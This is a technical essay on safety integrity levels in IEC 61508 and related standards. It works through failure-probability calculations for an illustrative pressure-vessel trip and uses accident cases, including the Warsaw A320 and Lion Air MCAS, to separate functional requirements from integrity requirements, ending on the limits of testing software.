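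Technicians carry out a proof test once a year. If the valve sticks the day after a test, it stays stuck for almost a year before anyone finds out, and if it sticks the day before a test, for only a day. On average, a hidden failure lasts for half the interval between tests. If $\lambda$ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and $T$ is the test interval, the chance that a demand at a random moment finds the device already failed is approximately

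$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A year has 8,760 hours, so the sensor contributes 0.0013 and the valve 0.0044. The trip fails if any of its three parts fails, and because all three probabilities are small, engineers can simply add them:

$$0.0013 + 0.0001 + 0.0044 = 0.0058$$

The calculated figure of 0.0058 is inside the SIL 2 band but above the target of 0.005. It corresponds to a rupture about every 86,000 years instead of every 100,000. Nobody knows a valve's failure rate precisely enough for that difference to mean much physically. Still, the 2003 text requires the calculated figure to be no higher than the specified target, and an owner who accepts 0.0058 will find it hard to explain why 0.007 is too high.

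Testing every six months halves the contributions of the sensor and the valve and brings the total down to about 0.0029. The formula leaves out the risk that testing itself adds. If technicians bypass the trip for four hours during each test while the compressor keeps running, the vessel has no trip for eight hours a year, which adds about 0.0009. With these figures, testing more often than about every three and a half months would raise the total, because the extra time in bypass would outweigh the benefit of finding failures sooner.

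PFDavg is an average over the time between tests. The chance of a hidden failure grows steadily during that time, so just before a yearly test it is about twice the average. For the vessel it reaches 0.0115, which is outside the SIL 2 band. This doesn't matter if demands are spread evenly over the year, but if the control system tends to fail in cold weather and the test is in March, the trip's chance of failing when needed will be higher than its PFDavg.

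The formula also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop presentation, checks this assumption for a shut-off valve by comparing a proof test with the valve's known failure modes. Its figures come from OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry.

| Failure mode | Share of failures | Test that finds it |
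|---|---|---|
| Failure to close | 32% | Stroke test (close the valve and open it again) |
| Structural deficiency | 24% | Visual inspection and stroke test |
| Other | 18% | Visual inspection |
| Internal leakage | 15% | Leak test |
| Delayed operation | 11% | Timed closure |

In the presentation's example, the proof test does not include a leak test, so it finds only 85 per cent of failures. The rest stay hidden until somebody restores the valve to as-new condition. If the vessel's valve follows the same pattern and has an overhaul every ten years, its PFDavg is

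$$0.85 \times \frac{\lambda \times 1\text{ year}}{2} + 0.15 \times \frac{\lambda \times 10\text{ years}}{2} = 0.0037 + 0.0066 = 0.0103$$

The valve alone would now put the trip in SIL 1. The failures the test misses are a small minority, but they last ten times as long and contribute more than all the others combined. In the Association's worked example, with three sensors and two valves, allowing for imperfect tests cuts the calculated risk reduction from 717 to 295.

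Under the 2003 text, failure rates may come from a recognised industry source or from the devices' earlier use in the same environment. A record of earlier use must be long enough to support the claimed mean time to failure with at least 70 per cent confidence. To support a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, a plant would need about 137 valve-years of operation with no failures. A site with 20 similar valves could collect that in about seven years, but the vessel's owner, with one valve, would need 137. IEC's 2025 draft of the next edition of IEC 61508-6, the part with guidelines for these calculations, adds an annex on estimating failure rates from field records with confidence intervals.

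### Two valves and their common causes

The owner could fit a second valve in the feed line instead of testing more often. Either valve could then stop the gas on its own, so in reliability terms the valves are in parallel, even though they sit one after the other in the pipe.

If the valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed at time $t$ after a test would be $(\lambda t)^2$. The average over the interval would be $(\lambda T)^2/3$. Squaring the single valve's average would give $(\lambda T)^2/4$, which is too low because both valves' chances of having failed are highest late in the interval. The correct average for the vessel is about 0.00003, roughly 170 times lower than with one valve.

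Real pairs of valves do not do nearly so well, because some failures affect both. The same dirt may jam them, or the same technician may reassemble both wrongly. Engineers represent this with a fraction $\beta$, the share of each valve's failures that also disable the other. In IEC 61508-6, as the 61508 Association sets it out, the formula for such a pair includes terms for diagnostics and repair times. These matter little here, and without them it reduces to

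$$\text{PFD}_{\text{valves}} = \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta \lambda T}{2}$$

With $\beta$ at 10 per cent and yearly tests, the first term is 0.00002 and the second is 0.00044. The pair is therefore about ten times better than one valve instead of 170 times, and common causes account for 95 per cent of what remains. With the sensor and the logic unit, the total is

$$0.0013 + 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0019$$

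This meets the target comfortably, and the single sensor is now the weakest part.

Nearly the whole result depends on $\beta$, but according to the 61508 Association, engineers typically take the most conservative value instead of evaluating it properly with the method in IEC 61508-6. This errs on the side of safety, but it gives designers no credit for measures that reduce common-cause failures. HSE points out that using different kinds of device helps against these failures, though not against random hardware faults. For example, using two valves of different makes would not make either one stick less often, but it would make them less likely to stick at the same time.

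Averages cause a similar problem between protection layers. If staff test the trip and the relief valve on the same day each year, both are most likely to fail in the same weeks. When hidden failures account for most of each layer's unreliability, the two fail together about a third more often than multiplying their average failure probabilities would predict. The trip's target would then have to drop from 0.005 to about 0.0038. Half-yearly tests or a second valve would still be enough to meet it.

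### Requirements that no failure rate satisfies

A safety integrity level requires a minimum of redundancy as well as a low enough PFDavg. In the 2003 text, this minimum is a hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous hardware faults that a group of devices can suffer and still do its job. For sensors and valves it is 0 at SIL 1, 1 at SIL 2 and 2 at SIL 3. The vessel's trip needs SIL 2, so by this rule it needs a second sensor and a second valve, even if half-yearly tests have brought its PFDavg down to 0.0029.

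According to a note in the standard, the rule exists because designing a safety function involves many assumptions and failure rates are uncertain. A calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten if somebody has copied a failure rate from a valve in cleaner service, and a second valve gives some protection against that error. The minimum drops by one if the plant has chosen a device because of its earlier use, users can adjust only process-related settings such as the measuring range, and a password or something similar protects those settings. The vessel's owner might therefore keep a single sensor and a single valve if it has good records of both. The 2016 edition relaxed the minimum itself, and a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode no longer needs a spare device.

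Fault tolerance depends on how devices are wired as well as how many there are. If either of two sensors can trip the valve, one can fail and the trip still works. Plants sometimes require both sensors to read high, to avoid needless shutdowns, but then a single failure disables the trip. The fault tolerance is then 0, and the sensors' contribution to PFDavg doubles from 0.0013 to 0.0026. A common compromise uses three sensors and trips the valve when any two read high, which tolerates one dangerous fault and prevents a single false alarm from causing a shutdown.

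Systematic failures, including software failures, have no rate to put into the formula, so the standards specify how people should work, with stricter measures at higher levels. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include checklists and semi-formal methods against mistakes in the specification, protection against unauthorised modification, and separation of equipment from heat and vibration. They divide a SIL requirement into hardware, software and systematic integrity, and a function qualifies for a level only if it meets all three at that level.

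Suppose the vessel's owner fits two sensors and two valves, and only one of each has to work. With yearly tests and $\beta$ at 10 per cent throughout, the PFDavg falls to 0.0007, which is in the SIL 3 band. But if the contractor developed the trip's software with methods suitable only for SIL 2, the function is still SIL 2, and better valves can't raise it.

The target of 0.005 came from a tolerable frequency of ruptures from any cause, but the calculation used to check it covers only hardware failures. With half-yearly tests, hardware failures account for 0.0029 of it, so the owner's figure of one rupture in 100,000 years holds only if systematic failures defeat the trip on fewer than about one demand in 500. No one has measured how often they do. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the SIL requirements as rules and guidance that make the effect of non-random causes negligible. That is the intention,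 but whether it is achieved for any particular trip remains a judgement about the quality of people's work. It therefore seems wise to leave some room below the target, although the formula can't be used to work out how much.

Operating experience could in principle close the gap, because it includes failures of every kind. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the required level, the level that analysis and testing support before installation, and the level that the plant's failure records show it achieves. At SIL 2, a low-demand function should fail less than once in 100 demands or tests. With one test a year and one demand every five years, the vessel's trip would take about 83 years to reach a combined total of 100.

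### The figure depends on the function

The valve's failure rate depends on both the valve and its specification, because what counts as a failure depends on what the valve must do. HSE makes this connection explicit by treating integrity as a combination of availability and performance. Performance means carrying out the function in time and under all relevant conditions, and it depends partly on how quickly the system responds.

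Of the 10 seconds that the vessel's trip has to respond, the valve may take 8, and it closes in 6 when new. After some years, dirt and wear might slow it to 7 seconds, and it would still pass its test. Now suppose the owner plans to install a more powerful compressor, and the engineers shorten the required response to 8.5 seconds, which leaves 6.5 for the valve. A valve that takes 7 seconds has become a failed valve. If such slow closures develop at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, the valve's dangerous failure rate rises from $10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, and its contribution with yearly tests rises from 0.0044 to 0.0066. The total becomes

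$$0.0013 + 0.0001 + 0.0066 = 0.0080$$

The equipment is the same as before. The target is too, because the demand rate, the relief valve and the tolerable frequency of rupture haven't changed. The table compares the three designs before and after the change.

| Design | PFDavg with 8 seconds for the valve | PFDavg with 6.5 seconds for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| One valve, yearly tests | 0.0058 | 0.0080 |
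| One valve, half-yearly tests | 0.0029 | 0.0040 |
| Two valves, yearly tests | 0.0019 | 0.0021 |

Only the first design misses the target of 0.005, and it missed it before the change too. But the design with half-yearly tests has lost half its margin. The calculated result for the two-valve design hardly changes, provided that $\beta$ stays at 10 per cent. That may be optimistic for slow closure, since dirt and wear act on both valves at once, so a careful engineer would check $\beta$ again after a change like this.

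The OREDA figures that the 61508 Association uses show the same dependence. Delayed operation makes up 11 per cent of the valve's failures and internal leakage 15 per cent. Whether either is dangerous depends on the closing time and leakage that a particular function permits. For a function that could wait several minutes and tolerate a small leak, up to a quarter of the recorded failures might not count as dangerous. The vessel's trip limits both closing time and leakage, so these failures count as dangerous for it.

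An owner could also improve the figure by weakening the function. If the specification required the trip only to send a closing signal to the valve, the calculation would leave out the valve, and the PFDavg with yearly tests would be 0.0014. This is well below the target, but it doesn't cover whether gas stops flowing into the vessel. An auditor who saw only "SIL 2, PFDavg 0.0014" couldn't tell whether the function included closing the valve. For the same reason, the rupture calculation is valid only if the 0.005 refers to the complete action, from the pressure reaching 16 bar to the valve shutting tightly enough and soon enough.

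The problem is worst when suppliers quote a SIL for an individual device, as they now do, because a valve manufacturer cannot know that one customer needs the valve to close in 6.5 seconds and another in a minute. HSE wants suppliers to state the test interval, diagnostic coverage and fault tolerance that each rating assumes, and it still requires the plant to confirm the SIL for the whole function. For the vessel, the engineer should also ask the manufacturer how slowly a valve had to close before it counted as a failure in the data.

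## When the specified function is wrong

The vessel's target of 0.005 rests on the assumption that closing the feed valve keeps the pressure below 20 bar. Suppose the hazard study overlooked fire, and one demand in 50 comes from a fire under the vessel rather than from a control failure. (Like all the vessel's numbers, this one is illustrative.) The heat raises the pressure to 16 bar and the trip closes the valve on time, but the pressure keeps rising because the fire is still heating the gas inside. Every component has worked, and the plant's records would show a successful trip.

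If the function is wrong for a fraction $q$ of demands, the chance that the trip fails to protect the vessel on any one demand is

$$q + (1-q)\,\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}$$

Better equipment reduces only the second term. The table gives the average time between ruptures for four versions of the trip. As before, there is one demand every five years, and the relief valve fails once in 100 demands.

| Design | PFDavg | Function right for every demand | Function wrong for one demand in 50 |
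|---|---|---|---|
| One valve, yearly tests | 0.0058 | 86,000 years | 19,000 years |
| Two valves, yearly tests | 0.0019 | 263,000 years | 23,000 years |
| Two sensors and two valves, yearly tests | 0.0007 | 714,000 years | 24,000 years |
| A trip that never fails | 0 | No ruptures | 25,000 years |

The owner accepts one rupture in 100,000 years. Once fire is counted among the demands, ruptures would be four times as frequent as that even with a perfect trip. A different function would help, such as a water spray that cools the shell or a valve that vents the gas.

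In this example the wrong function is useless in a fire but does no damage. Other wrong functions cause harm by acting when they shouldn't or by blocking an action that somebody needs, and making one of those more dependable means it causes that harm more consistently.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) makes a broader argument about the assumption, common in accident models, that accidents come from component failures and can be prevented by making components highly reliable or planning for their failure. Leveson accepts this assumption for the relatively simple electromechanical systems of the past but rejects it for modern systems that combine software, people and organisations. She may concede too much, since a vessel with one sensor and one valve is about as simple as a protected system gets, and reliable components still don't save it from the fire.

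### How often the specification is to blame

The figure engineers usually quote comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which covers 34 incidents involving control systems. The British regulator first issued the booklet in 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a notice for facilities managers, it describes 12 of the incidents, including a fatal crushing, an acid spillage and the listing of a drilling rig, and summarises the other 22. The percentages below are as published, and the numbers of incidents are calculated from them.

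| Origin of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44 per cent covers both halves of the specification, so it is not the share of incidents in which the function was wrong. The study's classification scheme, which Hodgins (2024) reproduces in *Design and implementation of safety systems*, has separate headings for the functional requirements specification and the safety integrity requirements specification. A trip that measures the wrong thing and a trip with too low a required integrity would both count towards the 15, and the figure doesn't show how many belong to each. Hodgins, who trains customers for an instrument manufacturer, misreads the 44 per cent in another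 way, describing it as cases of incorrect equipment, which leaves out the function altogether.

Accidents in the other rows of the table can also involve a wrong function. Johnson and Bowell, in *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents Involving Electrical, Electronic or Programmable*, describe the death of a mechanic inside a mill that churned gravel between two motor-driven screws. A circuit breaker had tripped and stopped the mill, and the mechanic climbed back in without switching the mill off. When an electrician reset the breaker, the mill restarted. About three months earlier, somebody had changed the controller's program so that power returned to any machine whose switch was still on. Johnson and Bowell suggest that an initial analysis might call this a modification failure, and in HSE's table it would presumably fall under changes after commissioning. But the modification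 got a function wrong, because a stopped machine should stay stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it.

The sample is also small. If the 34 incidents had been selected at random, the true share of specification errors could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the regulator chose them, and a regulator mostly learns of incidents that hurt somebody or released something. The sample also doesn't measure how many specifications are wrong, because a wrong specification causes no incident until the conditions that expose it arise. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE left it unchanged in the 2003 edition and maintains that the findings still apply despite substantial advances in technology.

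HSE planned a successor to the booklet that would cover more incidents and classify them by the phases of IEC 61508, as Bowell, Cleland and Emmet outline in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It does not seem to have replaced the original count, which Hodgins was still using in 2024. One obstacle was a shortage of suitable investigations. One company that Johnson and Bowell's project consulted had 750 incidents a year. Each year its staff investigated six in detail, and only one of the six included a special investigation of the control electronics, so the company would need 34 years to match HSE's sample.

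A larger count under the new scheme might still not have divided the 44 per cent into errors of function and errors of integrity, because Johnson and Bowell's list of causes has a single entry for an inadequate specification. For the earlier hazard and risk assessment, the list does separate failing to identify a hazard from misjudging its likelihood or consequences. That comes close to separating function from integrity, because a missed hazard tends to produce a missing or wrong function, while a misjudged likelihood produces a wrong integrity target.

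Individual cases are more informative here than the percentages. Two of the three cases below come from aviation, which has its own standards, so IEC 61508's terms apply to them only by analogy.

### An alarm that measured the wrong thing

O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz's book *What Went Wrong?*, opens with a water supply that normally had enough pressure for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff could bring in another supply. Then somebody shut off the water by mistake. The closed pipe held its pressure, so the alarm did not sound. Kletz explains that the instrument could detect low pressure, which was its assigned function, but could not detect that the water was unavailable, which was what its designers wanted.

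The fault is in the functional requirements, in the entry on measurements and trip points. No integrity requirement could have revealed it. Three sensors on the same pipe would have given the same misleading reading, and a technician who tested the alarm by lowering the pressure at the sensor would have heard it sound. Presumably the alarm would also have sounded once somebody opened a hydrant and released the trapped pressure, but by then they would have needed the water.

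Pressure was a reasonable proxy for available water as long as the pipe stayed connected to its source. To find the mistake, an engineer would have had to ask how the water could disappear without the pressure falling. An obvious answer is an isolating valve in the wrong position. A better function might have monitored the valve's position, or drawn off a little water at intervals to see whether the pressure recovered.

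### Brakes that waited for both wheels

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. Two people died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a delay of about nine seconds before the aircraft began to brake.

Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 has ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed, regardless of wheel speed. These conditions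 were needed because either device could bring an aircraft down if it deployed fully in flight. The logic therefore performed a safety function of its own, using compressed shock absorbers as evidence that the aircraft was on the ground.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots fast. They banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the left gear registered contact only nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers took another two seconds to deploy fully. The wheel brakes, which had a separate activation condition based on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

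The commission found the aircraft serviceable. More sensors on the landing gear would have correctly reported that the left side was not yet compressed. The report's description of what the devices did makes this a functional fault. Spoilers press an aircraft's weight onto its wheels by removing lift, but these spoilers needed the weight to be on the wheels before they would deploy.

It is harder to say how much the delay mattered. The aircraft covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns, and at the average deceleration it achieved, it would have needed about 310 more metres to stop. Immediate braking still might not have prevented the accident, because the aircraft was partly flying over those 755 metres and braking would have been weaker there than later on.

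The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes and treated the design features as contributing factors. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The function was arguably right for every landing within the limits, and the definition of safety integrity partly supports this view because it covers performance only under the stated conditions. But choosing those conditions is part of writing the specification, and braking is needed most when a landing has gone badly. The crew also had no way to override the lock in an emergency. The commission recommended that the manufacturer analyse the possibility of an emergency override, which would carry its own risk because a crew could then deploy the devices in the air.

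### One sensor and too much authority

In the third case, both halves were wrong. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight-control software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

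KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the investigation, records that MCAS took its data from only one sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor was faulty and had already caused trouble on the previous flight, according to the same summary. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the investigators' finding that MCAS relied too heavily on a single input. The sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was high, so MCAS pushed it down. The pilots trimmed it back up, but MCAS kept pushing it down.

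MCAS's reliance on one sensor was an integrity problem, because it determined how often the system acted on a false reading. Its ability to push the nose down repeatedly, with enough combined force to overcome the pilots, was a functional problem, because it determined how much harm a false reading did. Correcting either would have made the accident less likely. If MCAS had compared two sensors, it could have switched itself off when they disagreed. The same faulty sensor would have been a nuisance to the pilots if MCAS had been limited to one modest push. Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, made both changes.

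The two faults also had a common source. The Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had accepted a single sensor partly because of mistaken assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction. If engineers expect pilots to counter an unwanted push easily, they will rate its consequences as mild and require less integrity, and one sensor may then be enough to comply. How easily pilots can counter the push depends on how far and how often MCAS may move the tail, so an engineer who increased that movement would have had to revisit the integrity requirement, even with the same sensor. Changing the function of MCAS altered the calculated probability of failure, as it did for the vessel's trip, and also how low that probability needed to be.

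### What the car standards added

Car makers face the same problem with driver assistance, and they wrote a separate standard for it in addition to ISO 26262, their functional safety standard. ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its levels run from A to D and depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well people could control that situation. The standard does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is wrong.

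ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, covers much of what that leaves out. Published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, it deals with hazards from a function that works as designed but is inadequate, because of either its specification or the technical limits of the equipment. It also covers misuse that designers can reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting a lane-keeping system to steer unattended.

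Consider an invented car with automatic emergency braking, again with illustrative numbers. It is travelling at 30 metres per second, a little over 100 km/h, and a stopped car is ahead. The system needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the stopping distance is

$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} = 15 + 64 = 79 \text{ metres}$$

In ordinary light, the camera recognises a stopped car at 120 metres, which leaves ample room to stop. Against a low sun, it recognises the stopped car at only 70 metres, and the approaching car hits it at about 41 km/h.

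No component has failed here, so the case falls under ISO 21448, which calls a circumstance like the low sun a triggering condition. If the specification required recognition at only 60 metres, the specification was insufficient. If it required 80 metres in all light and the camera could not deliver that, the camera's performance was insufficient. A loose camera cable would instead fall under ISO 26262, and the answer might be to detect the lost connection and warn the driver.

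A second camera of the same kind would help little, because the same sun would dazzle it. Most of the remedies change the function. For example, the system could operate only at or below 28 metres per second when the sun is low, since the car can just stop in 70 metres from that speed. A radar would be another option, because the sun does not dazzle it.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving or restricting the function, as with the speed limit. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to reduce because developers must first find them through analysis, simulation and long periods of driving. In these terms, Kletz's closed valve was an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody closed it.

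### Does this leave a gap in the division?

The two car standards seem at first to confirm the division between function and integrity. The industry already had a detailed standard for malfunctions, which covers whether a system does what its designers intended, but found that it needed another for functions, covering whether the designers intended the right thing.

However, the car standards divide the problem differently from IEC 61508. IEC 61508 covers mistakes in both the functional and the integrity requirements, including a pressure trip set at 26 bar for a 20-bar vessel. ISO 26262 starts from a function that people want for reasons other than safety, such as keeping a car in its lane, and considers what happens if it malfunctions. The difference is understandable because a pressure trip exists only to prevent a hazardous event, so a trip that cannot prevent it has failed, whereas a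 lane-keeping system can perform its normal job and still put the car in danger. ISO 21448 covers that danger, and to that extent it fills a gap in ISO 26262 that IEC 61508 never had.

Another gap, which IEC 61508 shares, is that the vessel's specification does not record how likely the required action is to prevent a rupture. The fire example showed this gap. The integrity requirement limits PFDavg in the formula at the start, but nothing limits $q$. The standards rely on hazard studies, reviews and competent people to keep $q$ small. This is reasonable for a vessel with only a handful of ways to overpressure, since a careful team would probably think of fire. For a car on public roads, nobody can list every combination of light, weather and behaviour, so developers have to assume that some part of $q$ remains.

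ISO 21448 asks developers to set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk and a validation target that supports it, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. This sets a standard for whether the function is adequate, roughly as PFDavg does for how reliably it is carried out, though the evidence is harder to get. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of driving without any, and the result applies only if future roads resemble those in the test. The division between functional and integrity requirements therefore seems sound but incomplete, because the adequacy of the function needs its own evidence.

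Performance limits are also hard to classify as functional or integrity matters. Suppose the emergency braking system fails to recognise one pedestrian in 10,000, with no fault in any component. If the specification says "brake for pedestrians", each miss is a failure to perform the function and counts against integrity, although no hardware failure rate will predict it. If the specification says "brake for pedestrians that the camera recognises", the system has complied every time and the integrity figure excludes the misses, just as it would exclude valve failures if the vessel's trip only had to send a closing signal. Developers of machine-learned components constantly face this choice of wording, because such components routinely make mistakes when nothing is broken.

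## Integrity requirements for software and machine-learned components

With half-yearly tests, the vessel's trip meets its target only if systematic failures stop it from working on fewer than about one in 500 demands. IEC 61508 has no formula for checking this. It defines safety integrity as a probability that includes systematic failures, although according to the standard, engineers usually can't quantify them. All software failures are systematic, because programs don't wear out.

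The 1997 IEC draft deals with the difficulty partly through wording. It defines safety integrity as a "probability" but software safety integrity as a "measure that signifies the likelihood" of the software achieving its safety functions. Such a measure presumably need not be a number. The draft also sets separate integrity levels for software, on the same four-level scale it uses for whole safety functions.

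### Methods in place of a failure rate

SIL 2 sets a numerical target for the trip's hardware, which engineers compare with a calculated figure, but for the trip's software it determines the working practices people must follow. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) draws this as a bow tie, in which a risk assessment narrows to a single level and the level then fans out into a set of development practices. SIL 1 calls for sound basic engineering, such as repeatable and documented development, thorough checking and an independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigour.

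The draft third edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, grades its techniques by "systematic capability". According to IEC's list of changes, the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability. *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, describes systematic capability as a non-numerical quality. A component with systematic capability 3 is good enough for a SIL 3 function, but one with capability 2 is not. Developers can claim a higher capability by using more of the listed techniques.

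The levels originally had no failure rates for software. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), HSE introduced the levels in its guidelines for programmable systems because engineers thought that systematic failures could not be treated as probabilities. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to them, although they had begun as a substitute for such numbers. Other standards of the time were more cautious. Redmill describes a 1994 guideline for vehicle software that used phrases such as "extremely improbable" because nobody could measure very low software failure rates with confidence. A British defence standard of 1996 defined a SIL simply as an indicator of the protection needed against systematic failure.

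### Do the methods deliver the number?

Redmill says that following the development process prescribed for a safety integrity level (SIL) doesn't necessarily produce a system of that integrity, and that even where it did, nobody could prove it. Hamilton and Rees, whom Redmill cites, warn against concluding that a system is SIL 2 because the customer required SIL 2 and the developers followed the SIL 2 process. Those premises show only that the developers followed the process and collected the evidence that goes with it. Lindsay and McDermid, in a 1997 paper that Redmill also cites, complain that the standards concentrate on the process and give little guidance on assessing whether a system has reached the required integrity. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, observe that developers show software to be fit for use mainly by appealing to the standards.

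Engineers use a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but they would have to measure that rate to know whether the process succeeded. Johnson calls this reasoning circular in a lecture slide in *Safety Integrity Levels*.

Bishop sees no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates, and tests the link on a real project. The method depends on a worst-case argument about faults. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate $\phi$, and developers fix it the first time it does so. The chance that it survives $T$ hours of testing is $e^{-\phi T}$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is $\phi e^{-\phi T}$. A fault that causes frequent failures probably won't survive the test, and one that almost never causes any does little harm. The worst case lies between them, at $\phi = 1/T$, where the contribution is $1/(eT)$.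 For $N$ remaining faults, the failure rate after testing is therefore at most

$$\lambda \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

provided that the inputs in service resemble those in the test.

The project followed a SIL 1 process and produced 200,000 lines of new code. Its developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the trend in discoveries that 20 to 40 faults remained at release, one or two of them dangerous. The final test lasted 1,060 hours, so the formula gives a worst-case rate of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 in continuous mode requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

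Since the formula gives a worst case, the software may have been much better than this. It later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even the most optimistic estimate in the article, which Bishop calls unjustifiable, is only 14,000 hours. The system was still acceptable because other measures limited the consequences of its failures. This is a single project, although Bishop considers its data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

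Program size is part of the explanation. Good commercial practice produces about three faults per thousand lines, so a program with a million lines would have about 3,000. A standard that chooses methods by level alone does not account for this. For a program of 10,000 lines developed in the same way as the real project, Bishop expects about 0.05 dangerous faults to remain, or a 5 per cent chance that there is one. That would be enough for SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing. The vessel's trip logic might be only 100 lines long (again an illustrative figure), so a dangerous fault in it would be much less likely still, but the operating software inside the logic unit is far larger.

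Bishop therefore proposes redefining the software levels as limits on the expected number of dangerous faults. After 10,000 hours of testing, the limit would be 0.27 faults at SIL 1 and 0.027 at SIL 2, and it would fall tenfold again at each higher level. The requirement would still be numerical, but it would apply to something developers can influence and at least roughly estimate.

### How much testing would be enough

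A program can have a probability of failure, even though it always responds to the same inputs in the same way, because the demands on it vary randomly. Control failures can raise the pressure quickly or slowly, and some happen just as a technician is ending a bypass. If the program mishandles a particular combination of circumstances, its probability of failure is the chance that a demand involves that combination.

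*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats demands as repeated trials, like tosses of the same biased coin, so the chance of failure on each demand stays constant throughout the product's life. PFDavg instead measures the fraction of time a device is unavailable, which depends on proof tests and repairs. A proof test can reveal that a program has crashed, but not that it will mishandle a rare kind of demand.

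If the trip's program fails on one demand in 500, the chance that it handles $n$ demands in a row correctly is $(1 - 1/500)^n$. To have 99 per cent confidence that the program is at least as good as this, engineers need enough successes that a worse program would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of producing them:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln (1 - 0.002)} \approx 2{,}301$$

The vessel has one real demand every five years, so waiting for 2,301 of them would take about 11,500 years. If each simulated demand takes a minute, including the reset, the test takes about 38 hours.

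The next table shows how much failure-free testing would give 99 per cent confidence in the least demanding figure in each band.

| Level | Demand mode: demands | Continuous mode: years of running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 44 | 53 |
| SIL 2 | 459 | 530 |
| SIL 3 | 4,603 | 5,300 |
| SIL 4 | 46,050 | 53,000 |

At a minute each, even the SIL 4 demands would take only about a month to run, but in continuous mode testing is infeasible at the higher levels and slow at the lowest. Redmill, citing a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini, puts a dangerous failure rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour "at the very limit of practical testability", and SIL 1 is ten times stricter than that. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if engineers start with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has been failure-free for a given time has only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Butler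 and Finelli reached the same pessimistic conclusion in 1993 about testing life-critical software, such as flight controls. They added that writing several versions separately does not solve the problem, because nobody can test enough to show that the versions fail independently.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but only if each copy receives different and realistic inputs. Realism is the main difficulty in demand mode too. The simulated demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones, and somebody must know the right response to each. A team that forgot about fire in the hazard study will also leave it out of the simulator. The figure of 2,301 demands for the vessel's program also assumes no failures. With one failure, the program would need about 3,300, provided the engineers leave the fault in place. If they fix it, they have a new program and, strictly, have to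 start testing again.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues against the whole approach, saying that statistical evaluation makes unwarranted assumptions about software and produces overly optimistic failure rates. It quotes aviation guidance that safety assessors can't use the levels assigned to software as if they were hardware failure rates. But it also reports that IEC 61508-3 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software. The objection seems strongest where engineers have guessed the mix of demands. The vessel's program has one input, one output, and a short list of ways for the pressure to rise, so 2,301 well-chosen demands would be worthwhile evidence.

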